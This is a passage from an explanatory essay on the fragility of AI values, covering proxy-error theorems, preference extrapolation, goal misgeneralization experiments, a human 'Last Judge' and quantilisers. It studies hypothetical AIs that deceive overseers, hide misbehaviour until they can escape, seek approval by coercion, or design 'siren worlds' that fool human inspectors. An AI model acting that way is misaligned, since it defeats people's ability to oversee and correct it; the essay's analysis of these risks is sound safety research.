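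Cross and colleagues choose a measure of the proxy's error and prove how small that error must be to exclude catastrophe. In their model, researchers train an AI, check that its value function g is close enough to the human value function f, and then let it optimise the world. In the simplest version, the world has a finite number of states, and both functions score each state from 0 (the worst imaginable) to 1 (the best).

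An optimiser is any rule that takes a value function, a starting probability for each state and an amount of optimising power, k, and returns new probabilities. At k = 0, the probabilities stay the same. As k grows, the average score never falls, and the probability that the outcome scores within any given distance of the maximum approaches 1. The Boltzmann optimiser, for example, multiplies each state's starting probability by e^(k × g), where g is the state's score, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

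A value function is catastrophic if optimising it drives the average human value down to that of the worst state as k grows without limit, for every optimiser and every starting distribution. A partially catastrophic function only has to push the average to or below a chosen level, η. "Worst" means the worst state in the model, so an AI that always picks a lunch worth 0.7 over one worth 0.8 counts as catastrophic if those are the only two lunches.

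Cross and colleagues illustrate this with an AI that controls two railway switches as two trains approach a junction:

| Outcome | Human value | AI's value |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The researchers' test allows the AI to disagree with people about at most a fraction β of the states. This AI disagrees about one state in four, so it passes if β is 0.25 or more. If a Boltzmann optimiser starts with all four outcomes equally likely, the results are:

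| Optimising power k | Chance of a crash | Average human value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 31% | 0.49 |
| 10 | 70% | 0.26 |
| 50 | 99% | 0.01 |

The general result assumes that people value some states more than others and regard none as perfect. A catastrophic proxy can then pass the test exactly when β is at least 1/|X|, where |X| is the number of states. One such proxy copies f but raises the worst state's score to 1. It disagrees with f about only that state, and since no other state scores 1, every optimiser ends up in it. If β is any smaller, a proxy that disagrees with f about even one state fails, so only f itself passes. A junction with 20 switches has more than a million configurations, and the researchers would have to rule out an error in even one of them.

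The test is more forgiving if people regard some states as perfect. As long as f takes at least three different values, a catastrophic proxy then needs β to be at least

(number of perfect states + 1) / |X|,

because it has to lower every perfect state as well as raise the worst one. Suppose people gave a score of 1 to both trains going straight. An AI whose only error was to score the crash at 1 would have two favourites, and some optimisers would choose the harmless one, so it would not count as catastrophic. But a Boltzmann optimiser that started with equal probabilities would end up crashing the trains half the time. Passing a test that excludes catastrophic proxies is therefore a weak guarantee of safety.

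The test can also be too strict. An AI that scored every state 0.01 too low would fail because none of its scores would match people's, even though it would make exactly the choices they wanted.

### Thin spikes and wrong exchange rates

The continuous version of the model allows small differences between the AI's value function and people's. A state is a point in a bounded space with any number of dimensions, such as the positions of a fixed number of atoms in a box. Both functions are continuous and reach 0 and 1 somewhere. The AI passes if the probability that the two functions differ by more than α, at a point drawn from the test distribution, is below β. Cross and colleagues prove that for any α and β above zero, some catastrophic proxy passes.

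The proof constructs the proxy by adding a thin spike to f. The proxy follows f almost everywhere, with its highest values trimmed slightly, but climbs to 1 at a point where f is 0. However small the researchers make β, a thin enough spike will still pass. If a spike covers a millionth of the space and the researchers test 100,000 random points, there is about a 90% chance that every test misses it.

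The theorem requires the tests to be spread over the space so that no single point receives a fixed share of them. If f had only one worst point and the researchers tested only there, they would exclude total catastrophe, but a spike right beside that point could still bring human value arbitrarily close to 0.

A limit on the largest error would exclude these spikes. If g is within ε of f at every state, the state that g ranks highest is at most 2ε worse for people than the best one, because g can overrate the first and underrate the second by at most ε each. With ε = 0.1, the railway AI might send one train round the slower route, but it could never prefer the crash. But random testing can't establish such a limit, because it reveals little about the states it misses.

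In a third version, the AI values every attribute that people value, which avoids the omissions that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell studied. Both value functions rise continuously with each attribute, and they differ only in how much of one attribute they would trade for another. Cross and colleagues imagine an AI that runs a restaurant and cares about the number of meals and the customers' satisfaction. Suppose the owner thinks 100 extra meals are worth one point of satisfaction, but the AI has learned that 20 are:

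| Plan | Meals | Satisfaction | Value to owner | AI's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine cooking | 100 | 8 | 9 | 13 |
| Decent cooking | 200 | 7.5 | 9.5 | 17.5 |
| Gruel | 400 | 0 | 4 | 20 |

When the possible combinations of attributes are bounded, a partially catastrophic proxy exists for a level η if and only if people value some point on the Pareto frontier at η or less. The Pareto frontier is the set of combinations in which no attribute can rise unless another falls.

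Getting the list of attributes right provides some protection. The restaurant AI would never choose to close, because closing would serve no meals and satisfy no customers, which is worse than serving gruel on one attribute and no better on the other. Total catastrophe is possible only if the worst combination for people lies on the frontier, which Cross and colleagues consider an unnatural arrangement. They think arrangements that exclude even partial catastrophe are just as unnatural.

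### Existence and likelihood

These theorems prove that bad proxies can pass the tests, but they give no probability that training would produce one. Calculating that probability would require a distribution over the value functions training might produce. Cross and colleagues expect the most natural proxies to be well aligned when the test is strict, and they admit that their spike is not particularly natural.

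Machine learning seems to favour simple functions, and a spike over the worst state makes a function more complicated. But simplicity depends on the language used to describe the function. Until somebody specifies which functions are simple for a particular training method, a simplicity rule can make a given proxy almost as likely or unlikely as you like.

Real networks make errors somewhat like these spikes. Image classifiers are vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are pictures that fool the classifier but not people, as Carlsmith notes in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* But Kwa and colleagues searched two reward models for text with extreme scores and found nothing that would have distorted training much. A spike can do harm without being over the worst state. If most possible arrangements of matter are worthless to people, a spike in a random place would probably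 lead to a worthless future, which is all Yudkowsky's claim requires.

The theorems also describe only what happens as optimising power grows without limit, and the damage may not appear until that power is high. Suppose a world has a million states, all worth 0.95 except one that is worth 0, and the AI's only error is to score that one at 1. If a Boltzmann optimiser starts with every state equally likely, the chance of the bad outcome is about 2% at optimising power k = 200, 77% at k = 300 and 99.8% at k = 400. An AI that looked safe at one level of power could become dangerous after a modest increase. Cross and colleagues fear that this kind of runaway could happen without warning, and suggest designs that optimise less hard, such as quantilisers, which pick from a top fraction of the available actions.

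### Failures that a capable AI would recognise

Armstrong argues that a very intelligent AI would see what is wrong with total loneliness, and the same argument applies to any failure as obviously bad as a train crash. He expects any utility function that an AI can compute for a person to differ greatly, by many formal measures, from the ideal result of his synthesis, but he thinks it could still avoid terrible outcomes. He warns that such arguments need care, but he finds it hard to imagine an exception.

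Wei Dai, the reader who objected to this argument, thought Armstrong was proposing a separate algorithm that would give the AI a finished utility function. The railway AI would then use its intelligence only to reach the highest score. It could know everything about crashes, including how people feel about them, and still cause one because its table gives the crash a score of 1.

Armstrong intended the AI to approximate the ideal synthesis itself, so its understanding of people would help determine the scores. Dai then asked how anyone would tell an AI to do this, and why we should trust the ideal synthesis to capture what we care about. To address the first question, Armstrong proposed giving the AI an account of what the concepts refer to, a definition of the goal and a list of valid ways to approximate it. For the second, he pointed to the rest of his research programme. He said both questions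 needed more work.

Dai's objection therefore shows that Armstrong's argument works only if the AI's judgement that people would hate an outcome can lower that outcome's score.

### Knowing what people value and acting on it

Language models make it easier to imagine an AI that meets this condition, because they can often predict how people would judge a situation. Some people think this ability also weakens an older worry. Yudkowsky's *Complexity of value* describes an AI that must do the right thing without observing humans any further. Its preferences would have to contain a large amount of data, because no simple goal would lead it to act acceptably. A language model has already absorbed much of this kind of data from human writing. The optimists argue that if an AI can understand human preferences so easily, the complexity of those preferences can't be the main problem.

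Defenders of the worry answer that complexity makes it harder to get an AI to act on human values, even if the AI understands them. In a passage that Carlsmith quotes, Yudkowsky argues that reality "hits back" at false beliefs but not at a choice of utility function. An engineer's bridge will fall down if she misunderstands steel, but she can understand steel without caring about pedestrians. Developers can therefore give an AI good methods of reasoning and let it discover complicated facts, but they have to instil complicated preferences more directly.

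One defender gives the example of developers who train an AI to produce as much diamond as possible. The AI might instead develop the goal of getting as many digits of pi as possible, and produce diamond only because it believes this will help it get them. If it behaves in training just as an AI with the intended goal would, training would not correct it.

A critic replied that developers choose what training rewards, so training can penalise bad behaviour as reliably as false beliefs. For example, if a model learns never to lie, developers can penalise it for refusing to lie to Nazis, which moves a half-learned value closer to the full one. This works in situations that the trainers can recognise and judge, but it doesn't help with the AI whose goal is digits of pi, or with situations that nobody thought to include.

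Developers could try to close the gap between knowing human preferences and acting on them by making a language model's predictions of human judgement the AI's goal. A model that predicts those judgements well across its tests is still a proxy, though one that rarely disagrees with them. Under the theorems, such a proxy can give its highest score to a disaster, and an AI that searched hard enough would find it.

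Carlsmith still thinks knowledge makes good motives more likely. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, often compare AI training to natural selection, which favoured people who passed on their genes but produced people who use contraception. Carlsmith points out that evolution could not have given early humans the goal of spreading their genes, because they had no concept of it. A language model learns what honesty and harmlessness mean early in its training, so later stages can build on those concepts. This is a reason to think training is more likely to use the right concept, but the experiments with insecure code show that a model with the same concepts can also learn to behave like a villain.

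Yudkowsky now puts less weight on fragility. In a comment that Carlsmith quotes, he says current methods are too crude to produce a near miss, such as an AI that cares about love, fun and novelty but not music. He expects an AI to get parts of the goal roughly right on its training cases, but the outcomes that score highest to be far from what its designers hoped. If he is right, a proof that tiny errors can be fatal is irrelevant to the first powerful systems, because their errors will be large.

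### Fragility between people

The usual argument for fragility is that extremal failure will make any two slightly different value functions diverge. Carlsmith points out that this argument isn't specific to AI, so it should also apply to any two people whose values differ slightly.

Some of his friends would be content with a future of endlessly repeated bliss, or with pleasant lives inside illusion machines, two futures that Yudkowsky calls nearly worthless. If they still held these views after reflection, they would be as dangerous to Yudkowsky's values as an AI that makes paperclips. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, while negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering. They agree about most ordinary charity, but with unlimited power the classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss and the negative utilitarians might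 empty it of life. Taken strictly, the argument gives a person reason to fear her own values next year, since reading a book or falling in love could change them.

One reply is that people's values would converge if they all reflected for long enough. Carlsmith calls this a strong and convenient hypothesis that nobody has defended. Another reply is that people differ much less from each other than from an AI. He accepts this, but says it doesn't establish how small a difference has to be to avoid catastrophe. He thinks many people would create a far better future than a paperclip maker would, which suggests that value is less fragile than the strict version implies.

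Fragility also depends on the content of the values. Many different futures would satisfy someone who mainly wants to prevent suffering. A powerful person who cared even a little about what others want might leave them enough resources to live as they like. If diminishing returns make a person's values safer to optimise, designers could try to give an AI values with diminishing returns too.

Carlsmith concludes that much of the danger comes from giving any single agent unchecked power. Societies have never depended on everyone having the same utility function, because laws and rival powers limit what each person can do. He doesn't think competition among many AIs would be enough to make the world safe, since people would still need enough power to protect themselves. But his argument is a serious problem for any plan to have an AI optimise the universe for one person's extrapolated values,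 however accurately it predicts them.

### When a near match is enough

In his essay on human-like motives, Carlsmith grants that value is fragile for an AI that pursues long-term outcomes as hard as it can, but he says developers don't need to build such an AI. They could instead build one that follows instructions and refuses to seize power, and he thinks its motives could be somewhat strange without causing disaster.

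He imagines one AI that cares about honesty and another that cares about "schmonesty", a slightly different concept that led to the same behaviour throughout training. If honesty stops the first AI from tricking its way into power, schmonesty may well stop the second. People's concepts of honesty differ too. Bob and Sally might disagree about some bizarre hypothetical case, but that alone is little reason to expect Bob to lie in an unusual situation where you trust Sally to be honest.

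Carlsmith compares this to the difference between recognising a cat and designing the most catlike image possible. A classifier with a slightly odd concept of cats can sort most new photographs correctly, but a search for the image it rates highest might produce something that doesn't look like a cat to people. He thinks a rule against lying should work more like the classifier. An honest person rules out lies and then chooses among the remaining actions for other reasons, rather than looking for the most honest one.

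This is a good reason to expect small errors to matter less in a rule than in a goal, but Carlsmith acknowledges that an AI that also has an ambitious goal may search for harmful actions that the rule fails to exclude. For example, an AI that will not lie might find a way to take over without lying. One commenter on the essay doubts that current training would make such rules central to an AI's motives. Another argues that good behaviour under supervision is weak evidence, because an AI that cared only about its reward would behave well until it could escape. Carlsmith says he would be much more worried about relying on strange motives in a superintelligence than in a system of intermediate ability, whose options people can still restrict.

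The accuracy the extrapolation needs therefore depends partly on how the AI uses it. An AI that uses extrapolated preferences to reject actions people would hate can get many unusual cases slightly wrong and still be useful. Carlsmith grants the fragility argument for the kind of AI that searches all possible futures for the one those preferences rank highest.

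## Building safeguards into the extrapolation

An AI that ranks possible futures by a person's extrapolated preferences is bound to get some rankings wrong, but its designers can try to keep the mistakes from being terrible. Armstrong's synthesis of partial preferences includes several rules for this purpose. These rules change the scores the AI gives to outcomes but don't limit how hard it searches for the highest-scoring one.

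### Weights for strange situations

Suppose an AI has asked a woman hundreds of short questions about what she wants. Most concern ordinary life, but one is whether she would like her mind copied into a computer, and she immediately says she would love it. Armstrong's discount for opinions about extreme situations would apply to this answer. Another reason for the discount is that people often greatly overestimate how long reaching a goal will satisfy them.

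Say her present life scores 3 and her enthusiasm gives copying a score of 10. If the AI counts opinions about extreme situations at a quarter of their strength, copying drops to 2.5. Nobody can say whether the copy would be her, so the AI also subtracts a point as the slight penalty on ambiguous extreme situations. The penalty is there because a compromise made under so much uncertainty might lose part of what she values. Copying now scores 1.5, less than her present life, so the AI leaves her as she is. Strong enough reasons can overcome the penalty. If she had given copying 20 points, it would have scored 4 and the AI would have gone ahead.

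These rules mainly guard against amplification by stopping one strong opinion about an unfamiliar case from outweighing everything she has judged from experience. But they can cause a reversal. Suppose the idea of being copied horrifies her and she gives it −10, while the AI has generalised her dislike of illness and gives copying 7 points because computers don't fall ill. If the AI counted her horror at full strength, copying would score −4. At a quarter of its strength, copying scores 3.5, and the AI copies her against her wishes.

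Armstrong admits that his synthesis involves many arbitrary choices and hopes they don't matter much. Here the size of the discount does matter, since copying would score only 1 at half strength. Designers could discount enthusiasm and leave horror at full strength, but the AI would then also preserve every prejudice against new things.

Armstrong relies on a strong general preference against killing everyone to block reversals that come from combining narrow preferences. This works only if that preference is exempt from the discount and covers the disaster in question. It would not stop an AI from putting everyone into a permanent, dreamless sleep, for example, because that would kill nobody. A broader preference that people go on leading lives they would recognise would rule this out, but it would leave the AI more to interpret. No weighting rule prevents the AI from being indifferent to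 something that none of her answers mention.

Armstrong warns against adding exceptions to a method until nobody can think of another problem, because the problems that remain are probably ones nobody can foresee. He would give the AI a reason for each exception. For example, designers might tell the AI to ignore what employees say they want when their boss is listening. If the AI also knows that the reason is that what people say can differ from what they think, it can apply the same correction to a patient trying to please a doctor.

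### A smooth minimum for fragile values

Armstrong is content to add up some of his values. He wants less poverty and a lower risk of human extinction, and if maximizing the sum meant working on only one of them, he would accept that as the best use of his effort. He also values being generous and reading interesting books, but he would complain if maximizing the sum meant never reading again. He calls preferences about the sort of person you want to be "identity preferences". They seem more fragile to him than preferences about the world, and he suggests combining them with a smooth minimum, a formula that depends mostly on whichever value is least satisfied.

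Suppose a man has ten free hours a week. Let G be his hours of volunteering and R his hours of reading, with weights of 1.1 and 1.0. A sum scores each week at 1.1G + R. Armstrong's smooth minimum is

(1.1 × G × e^(−G) + 1.0 × R × e^(−R)) / (e^(−G) + e^(−R)).

The factor e^(−G) shrinks quickly as G grows, so the larger value has little influence on the result.

| Volunteering | Reading | Sum | Smooth minimum |
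|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 11.0 | 0.00 |
| 8 | 2 | 10.8 | 2.02 |
| 5 | 5 | 10.5 | 5.25 |
| 2 | 8 | 10.2 | 2.21 |

Under the sum, he would give up reading to gain half a point over the even split. The smooth minimum gives a week without reading a score near zero, and its highest-scoring week has about 4.9 hours of volunteering and 5.1 of reading. It is also much less sensitive to a wrong weight. If the AI mistakenly gave volunteering a weight of 11, he would still spend all ten hours volunteering under the sum, but only about 4.1 under the smooth minimum.

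That last change is in the wrong direction, since a heavier weight on volunteering produced less of it. The formula gives most influence to the lower value, so the AI keeps volunteering low to make its large weight count. The problem is worse if his eyesight fails and reading can't rise above 1. The formula then scores nine hours of volunteering below two, so an AI that followed it would favor leaving the other seven hours empty. Armstrong offers the formula only as an example. A different smooth minimum, −ln(e^(−G) + e^(−R)), rises whenever either value rises, so it avoids both faults, although the extra volunteering would still add very little to the score.

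Either version needs a common scale for the values. If the AI counted reading in pages, at 30 an hour, it would try to keep pages and hours of volunteering roughly equal, so he would read for less than half an hour a week. With a sensible scale, a smooth minimum protects well against amplification and the total loss of any value it includes. It doesn't protect a value the designers left out, and if the AI has the sign of a value wrong, the formula will keep the AI acting on that mistake.

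### Generating rival generalisations

Armstrong's other main proposal, concept extrapolation, is meant for cases where the AI may have learned the wrong version of a value. The AI generates several generalisations that fit its training data, finds new cases on which they disagree, and then either asks a person or acts cautiously.

In *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, an interview on the AXRP podcast, Armstrong describes a test that his company, Aligned AI, built from pictures of faces. Every smiling face in the labelled set has the word "happy" written on it, and every other face has "sad". An AI could fit these labels perfectly by reading either the expression or the word. It then receives unlabelled pictures in which some smiling faces have "sad" written on them. The test is whether the AI can produce both rules once it sees that the expression and the word don't always match.

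A person would notice two rules. In a simpler task, each picture shows a zero above another zero or a one above another one. People see a top digit and a bottom digit, but an AI could also sort the pictures correctly by any of hundreds of smaller features, such as the upper left curve of a zero. Armstrong's group found that the unlabelled data indicate which rules are worth separating. The AI should separate top from bottom if the new pictures show a zero above a one, and left from right if they show digits made of mismatched halves. An AI that has never seen or imagined two features apart has no such evidence that it should separate them.

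Once the AI has candidate rules, ten yes-or-no answers can pick one from about a thousand, as long as each answer eliminates half of those left. But the person has to understand the questions. One reader of Armstrong's work pointed out that although a programmer can print out a few pictures, they can't print out an abstract concept inside a very advanced AI. The AI could work out for itself how to ask, but only if it already had the goal of learning what people meant, which is the goal the method was supposed to secure.

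If the AI can't ask, Armstrong suggests that it maximise a cautious mixture of the candidate goals. For example, an AI that has learned from videos of happy people might be unable to tell whether to make people happy or make more such videos. If it could make one person happy or produce a million videos with the same resources, it would maximise the plain sum of the two scores by putting everything into videos. To maximise the sum of their logarithms, it would split the resources equally, however few resources each video takes, because doubling a number adds the same amount to its logarithm whatever the number was. Half the resources would be wasted on videos, but the rest would go to making people happy. With a hundred candidate goals, the right one would get only 1% of the resources.

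The method can prevent all three failures if the correct generalisation is among the candidates. Armstrong expects it often will be. "Make people happy" explains the videos slightly less well than "make videos", but far better than any theory about share prices or the moons of Jupiter, so an AI that understands the world should find it. He says he believes this strongly but has not proven it.

### Experiments with CoinRun

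The best-known experiments use CoinRun, the video game in which agents learned to run to the right and ignored the coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Di Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave agents 10 points for reaching the coin and no other reward. Because the coin was always on the right in training, going right earned the same reward as getting the coin. The researchers also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Agents trained with more of these levels missed the coin less often.

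In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) reproduced the failure and found that a little variety in coin placement fixed it. An agent trained with coins spread evenly over the rightmost 20% of each level learned to collect coins anywhere. Designers who know which feature to vary may not need concept extrapolation, which is meant for cases they failed to anticipate.

Aligned AI tried to fix the problem without moving the coin in rewarded training. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that the company first reproduced the failure in a standard agent trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps. The company's own agent, ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), also trained with the coin on the right, then continued to learn without reward information on levels with the coin elsewhere. The algorithm compared the new scenes with those that had or hadn't earned a reward before,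 and used two candidate reward functions. ACE used a single bit of extra information to choose which one to pursue, while a "prudent" version went without that bit and maximised the average of the two. According to the company, ACE goes back for the coin in a situation where the standard agent gets stuck.

Two groups have therefore confirmed the failure, but the evidence for ACE comes from its developer and from a simple game with only two candidates. The general approach has some independent support from academic work. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) describes a similar method that learns several rules from ambiguous labels, then uses a few new labels to choose between them. The paper reports substantially better performance when the original labels are very ambiguous.

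Both methods used data from the new setting. An AI considering a drastic change to the world may have no such data until it has made the change. Even with data, people may not know which generalisation they want. Armstrong thinks people have sometimes generalised well, for instance when they extended the principle that "all men are created equal" to votes for women. He told AXRP that no theory shows that alignment by this route must succeed or must fail, and that people will have to find out by experiment how hard it is.

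### The Last Judge and siren worlds

Any of these rules could contain a mistake that its designers missed, so Yudkowsky considered adding a final check. The programmers would appoint a "Last Judge", chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, who would look at the predicted outcome and could only approve or veto it. The judge could block a reversal, an amplification or a case of indifference if they noticed it, but couldn't correct it.

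The judge would also have to distinguish a bad future from one that is merely shocking. Yudkowsky imagines a society that respects each infant's own wishes so strictly that infants become strange superintelligences and never develop into people as we know them. The judge would see weeping parents, read sophisticated philosophical justifications, and have to decide whether to shut the AI down. Yudkowsky expects he would get some questions like this wrong. He leaves open whether the design needs a judge, while Armstrong calls one a sensible precaution, especially when the harm from errors could outweigh the benefit of perfection.

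Armstrong also described how an evil AI could defeat the judge. If people inspected future worlds designed by the AI and built any they approved, the AI would design a siren world. This world would look irresistible but hide terrible suffering in details too complex for the judge to check. The judge might find it strange at first, then gradually see their own half-formed ideas about a good life confirmed and every doubt answered.

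If siren worlds are possible, a search through all possible worlds for the one that most impresses the judge could find one even without an evil designer. Good worlds might be more common, since hiding suffering takes extra machinery, but the search picks whichever world looks best. Armstrong uses the term "marketing worlds" for worlds that rank highest for this reason. They need not hide anything evil, but everything in them is directed at seeming good. For example, an AI that controls lifelike puppets can outscore one that looks after free and happy people, because the puppets can do whatever scores highest on the inspector's test, while the people will sometimes argue, sulk or forget to mention that they are happy. If an automatic check is added before the human one, the winning world just has to pass both.

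A Last Judge is in a better position when they look only once, at an outcome that nobody selected for its appeal. But designers will probably revise a rejected AI and try again, which is also a form of selection. If the judge wrongly approves 5% of bad designs and the designers submit 20 bad designs, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%.

Cederborg raises other objections in *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI*. He considers a judge who is an extrapolated, wiser version of a man called Steve. The procedure that produces this judge might share a mistaken assumption with the AI that the judge is supposed to check. In Cederborg's example, the designers misunderstand what a human mind is and extrapolate something that isn't quite Steve. The result understands everything, including that it isn't human, and feels that it has no right to veto a human project. It therefore approves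 the AI, and the real Steve doesn't object because he never understood the problem.

Cederborg argues that requiring the judge to approve of the procedure that created him makes matters worse, because it favours judges who can't see what is wrong with the procedure and who will miss the same fault in the AI's goal. He adds that frightened designers might switch off a judge who kept saying no, especially if a rival were about to launch something worse. He doesn't oppose having a judge, but compares it to a seatbelt, which helps a sensible driver and endangers one who thinks it makes crashes harmless.

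### Correcting an AI's desires or leaving them alone

Designers could also correct the AI throughout its lifetime. Franklin and colleagues consider continual retraining essential to concept extrapolation, because the world keeps changing. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes considers a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) that learns somewhat like a brain, and argues that both too much correction and too little are dangerous.

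Such an AI would have one process for learning facts and another for learning desires. Someone who hears that the capital of Uganda is Kampala learns a fact without wanting anything new, while someone who tries a new activity and loves it acquires a desire. A reward function written by the designers would shape the AI's desires in a similar way, and the longer the process ran, the more closely those desires would match the reward, including its flaws. If the reward depended partly on human approval, the AI might learn to value approval far above everything approval was supposed to measure, and to seek it by any means, such as kidnapping people's families to make them give it.

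The designers could instead give the AI a desire for "human flourishing" and then stop the updates. But the AI's concept of flourishing would shift as it continued to learn about the world. Byrnes asks what it would do about an unhappy religious fundamentalist whom it could talk out of his faith. The ideas bundled into "flourishing" conflict on whether it should. A person would think it over and consult her feelings about other people, but the AI might form a preference almost at random, or dislike every option and do nothing. It might also replace its confused concept with new ones to which it attaches no value, and become indifferent to human flourishing.

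He thinks people underestimate this problem because "human flourishing" is close to a synonym for "good". When people ask whether a strange future counts as flourishing, they apply their whole moral judgement to it, so the concept seems easy to extend. An AI without human social instincts would have only the concept, without the moral judgement people use to apply it.

Stopping the updates early would work if an AI learned the right desire before the flaws, but Byrnes doubts that it would. "Don't mislead people" is no simpler than "don't get caught misleading people", and an AI would probably learn not to get caught first, because people show their annoyance when they catch it. He thinks stopping some updates and allowing others is more promising. On his account, people learn compassion from those who are physically present, and their brains don't revise it when nobody is there. Most people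 therefore don't learn to cheat absent friends, even if they could get away with it. A similar arrangement might help an AI, but he has no design that resolves the dilemma.

A commenter on the essay replied that current models such as Claude Opus already reason in detail about somewhat unfamiliar cases, using moral intuitions drawn from human writing and later training. The commenter also doubted that social instincts account for most of human morality, because for most of history almost nobody objected to slavery, though many saw enslaved people suffer every day. It took culture and argument to extend compassion to them. If the commenter is right, an AI that learns from human culture may have much of what it needs to extrapolate human preferences.

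Byrnes had anticipated part of this reply. The internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it, so a question about a strange future technology may be familiar to a language model. He worries about cases as new as today's world would be to an ancient Egyptian. He expects blatant failures there but admits he has no crisp argument for this. The prediction is also hard to test, because any question a person can think to ask may resemble something the model has already read.

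## Limiting how hard the extrapolated values are pursued

Designers who can't check an AI's account of human values in truly new cases can assume the account has faults and limit how hard the AI pursues it. An AI that always takes the highest-scoring action will find the action whose score is most badly inflated, while one that settles for a fairly good action will probably miss it.

### Quantilisers

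Jessica Taylor proposed the best-known design of this kind in 2015. Her quantiliser starts with a trusted distribution of actions, such as those a person might take in the same position, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. It ranks these actions by their proxy scores, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one at random according to the weights. It imitates the person when q = 1 and approaches an ordinary maximiser as q shrinks towards zero.

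MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Taylor worked, gives her main result: a quantiliser's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the trusted distribution. The reason is simple. If D(a) is the trusted probability of action a, and Q(a) is the quantiliser's, then

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q,

because keeping only the top fraction q makes no action more than 1/q times as likely. Multiplying each action's probability by its harm and adding up gives the bound. The reason the proxy is wrong doesn't matter, so the bound covers reversal, amplification and indifference alike.

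Suppose a human stockbroker has a one in a million chance of making a trade that crashes the market, and that this trade is the most profitable one available. An AI that maximised profit would make it every time. A quantiliser with q = 0.01 would make it one time in 10,000. Demski and Garrabrant compare this to taking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it. The designers only have to trust the stockbroker's possible trades as a whole, not each individual trade.

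Designers can't easily tell how small q should be. Suppose the most profitable 0.1% of the broker's possible trades are all harmful, the next 0.9% are excellent and safe, and the rest are ordinary. With q = 0.5, the AI nearly always makes an ordinary trade. With q = 0.01, it makes an excellent trade 90% of the time and a harmful one 10% of the time. With q = 0.001, it makes only harmful trades. The designers don't know these percentages. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) studies a quantilising agent whose threshold the designer sets by hand, and leaves open how an agent could adjust it from experience.

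### Repeated actions and unsafe starting points

A one-in-10,000 risk of a crash is small for a single trade, but over 10,000 independent trades the chance of at least one crash is 63%. The human broker's chance over the same number of trades is about 1%.

The risk of harm that takes several steps can grow much faster. Suppose a crash requires three particular trades in a row, and the broker has a one in 1,000 chance of making each, or one in a billion of making all three. A quantiliser with q = 0.01 that chooses each trade separately could have a one in ten chance of making each and a one in 1,000 chance of making all three, which is a million times the broker's risk. MIRI reports Taylor's finding that ordinary quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games.

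The AI could instead rank whole sequences of trades and pick one from the top 1%. The three-trade crash would then be at most 100 times as likely as under the broker. But over 10,000 trades the broker's own risk of a single-trade crash is already about 1%, and 100 times that is nearly 100%, so the bound no longer guarantees anything.

The same thing happens whenever the trusted distribution is unsafe. If one trade in 100 is fraudulent and fraud pays best, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 commits only fraud. It could also delegate its work to a maximiser. MIRI replies that a quantiliser will avoid this if such delegation is very unlikely under the trusted distribution. That was easier to assume in 2015 than it is now, when people routinely give tasks to AI systems.

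Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, examines another assumption. He divides an action's true value into the proxy score and a hidden part that the proxy omits, and assumes that the demonstrations' average hidden loss is at most k. If the hidden part has an upper limit, a quantiliser has the best possible guarantee. When hidden effects can only be harmful, this guarantee is the quantiliser's average proxy score minus k/q. If the hidden part instead has a lower limit, either pure imitation or pure maximising offers a better guarantee. If it has neither limit, only imitation offers any guarantee.

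Suppose that, of every 100 demonstrated actions, one has a hidden benefit of 1,000 and another has a hidden cost of 1,000, so the hidden effects average zero. If only the costly action scores in the top half, a quantiliser with q = 0.5 takes it 2% of the time and never takes the beneficial one, for an average hidden loss of 20. The loss grows in proportion to the size of the hidden effects, so it has no upper limit. Human actions plausibly do have large benefits that nobody thinks to record, such as keeping other people's trust.

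Carey also tested quantilisers in three simulated tasks. In the first, a car had to reach a finish line on a hill, but the proxy rewarded it for being far to the right. In the second, a one-legged robot had to hop forwards, and the proxy rewarded leaning. The third was a pinball game in which players could score by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which Carey counted as cheating. The demonstrations came from 901, 3,835 and 380 recorded attempts respectively.

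The quantilisers had better true performance than the maximisers in all three tasks. In the hopping task, the quantiliser with q = 0.01 also did much better than the plain imitator, but in the other two tasks the quantilisers did somewhat worse than it. One of those two was Pinball, the only task where the theory gave a guarantee, so the results don't follow the theory closely.

Best-of-n sampling with 100 answers comes close to quantilising, since it makes no answer more than 100 times as likely as it would be if the model gave only one. For a long task, the model would have to produce 100 complete plans and have some way to judge them before carrying any out. Training a system to behave like a quantiliser from the start is harder, and a participant in a discussion published by Forethought, a research organisation, calls it an open problem.

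### Choosing under uncertainty about values

A quantiliser treats its proxy as a single ranking of unknown quality. An AI could also keep several candidate accounts of what people want and become more cautious where they disagree. Suppose an AI advises a village with a malarial marsh, and considers three candidates equally likely:

| Plan | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 | Candidate 3 | Average | Average minus one standard deviation | Worst case |
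|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the marsh | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Drain one corner | 12 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 5.4 | 4 |
| Drain all of it | 40 | 10 | −20 | 10 | −14.5 | −20 |

An AI that maximises the average drains the whole marsh because one candidate assigns draining it such a high value. An AI that lowers each estimate by one standard deviation, a measure of how much the candidates disagree, drains one corner. An AI that maximises the worst case leaves the marsh alone.

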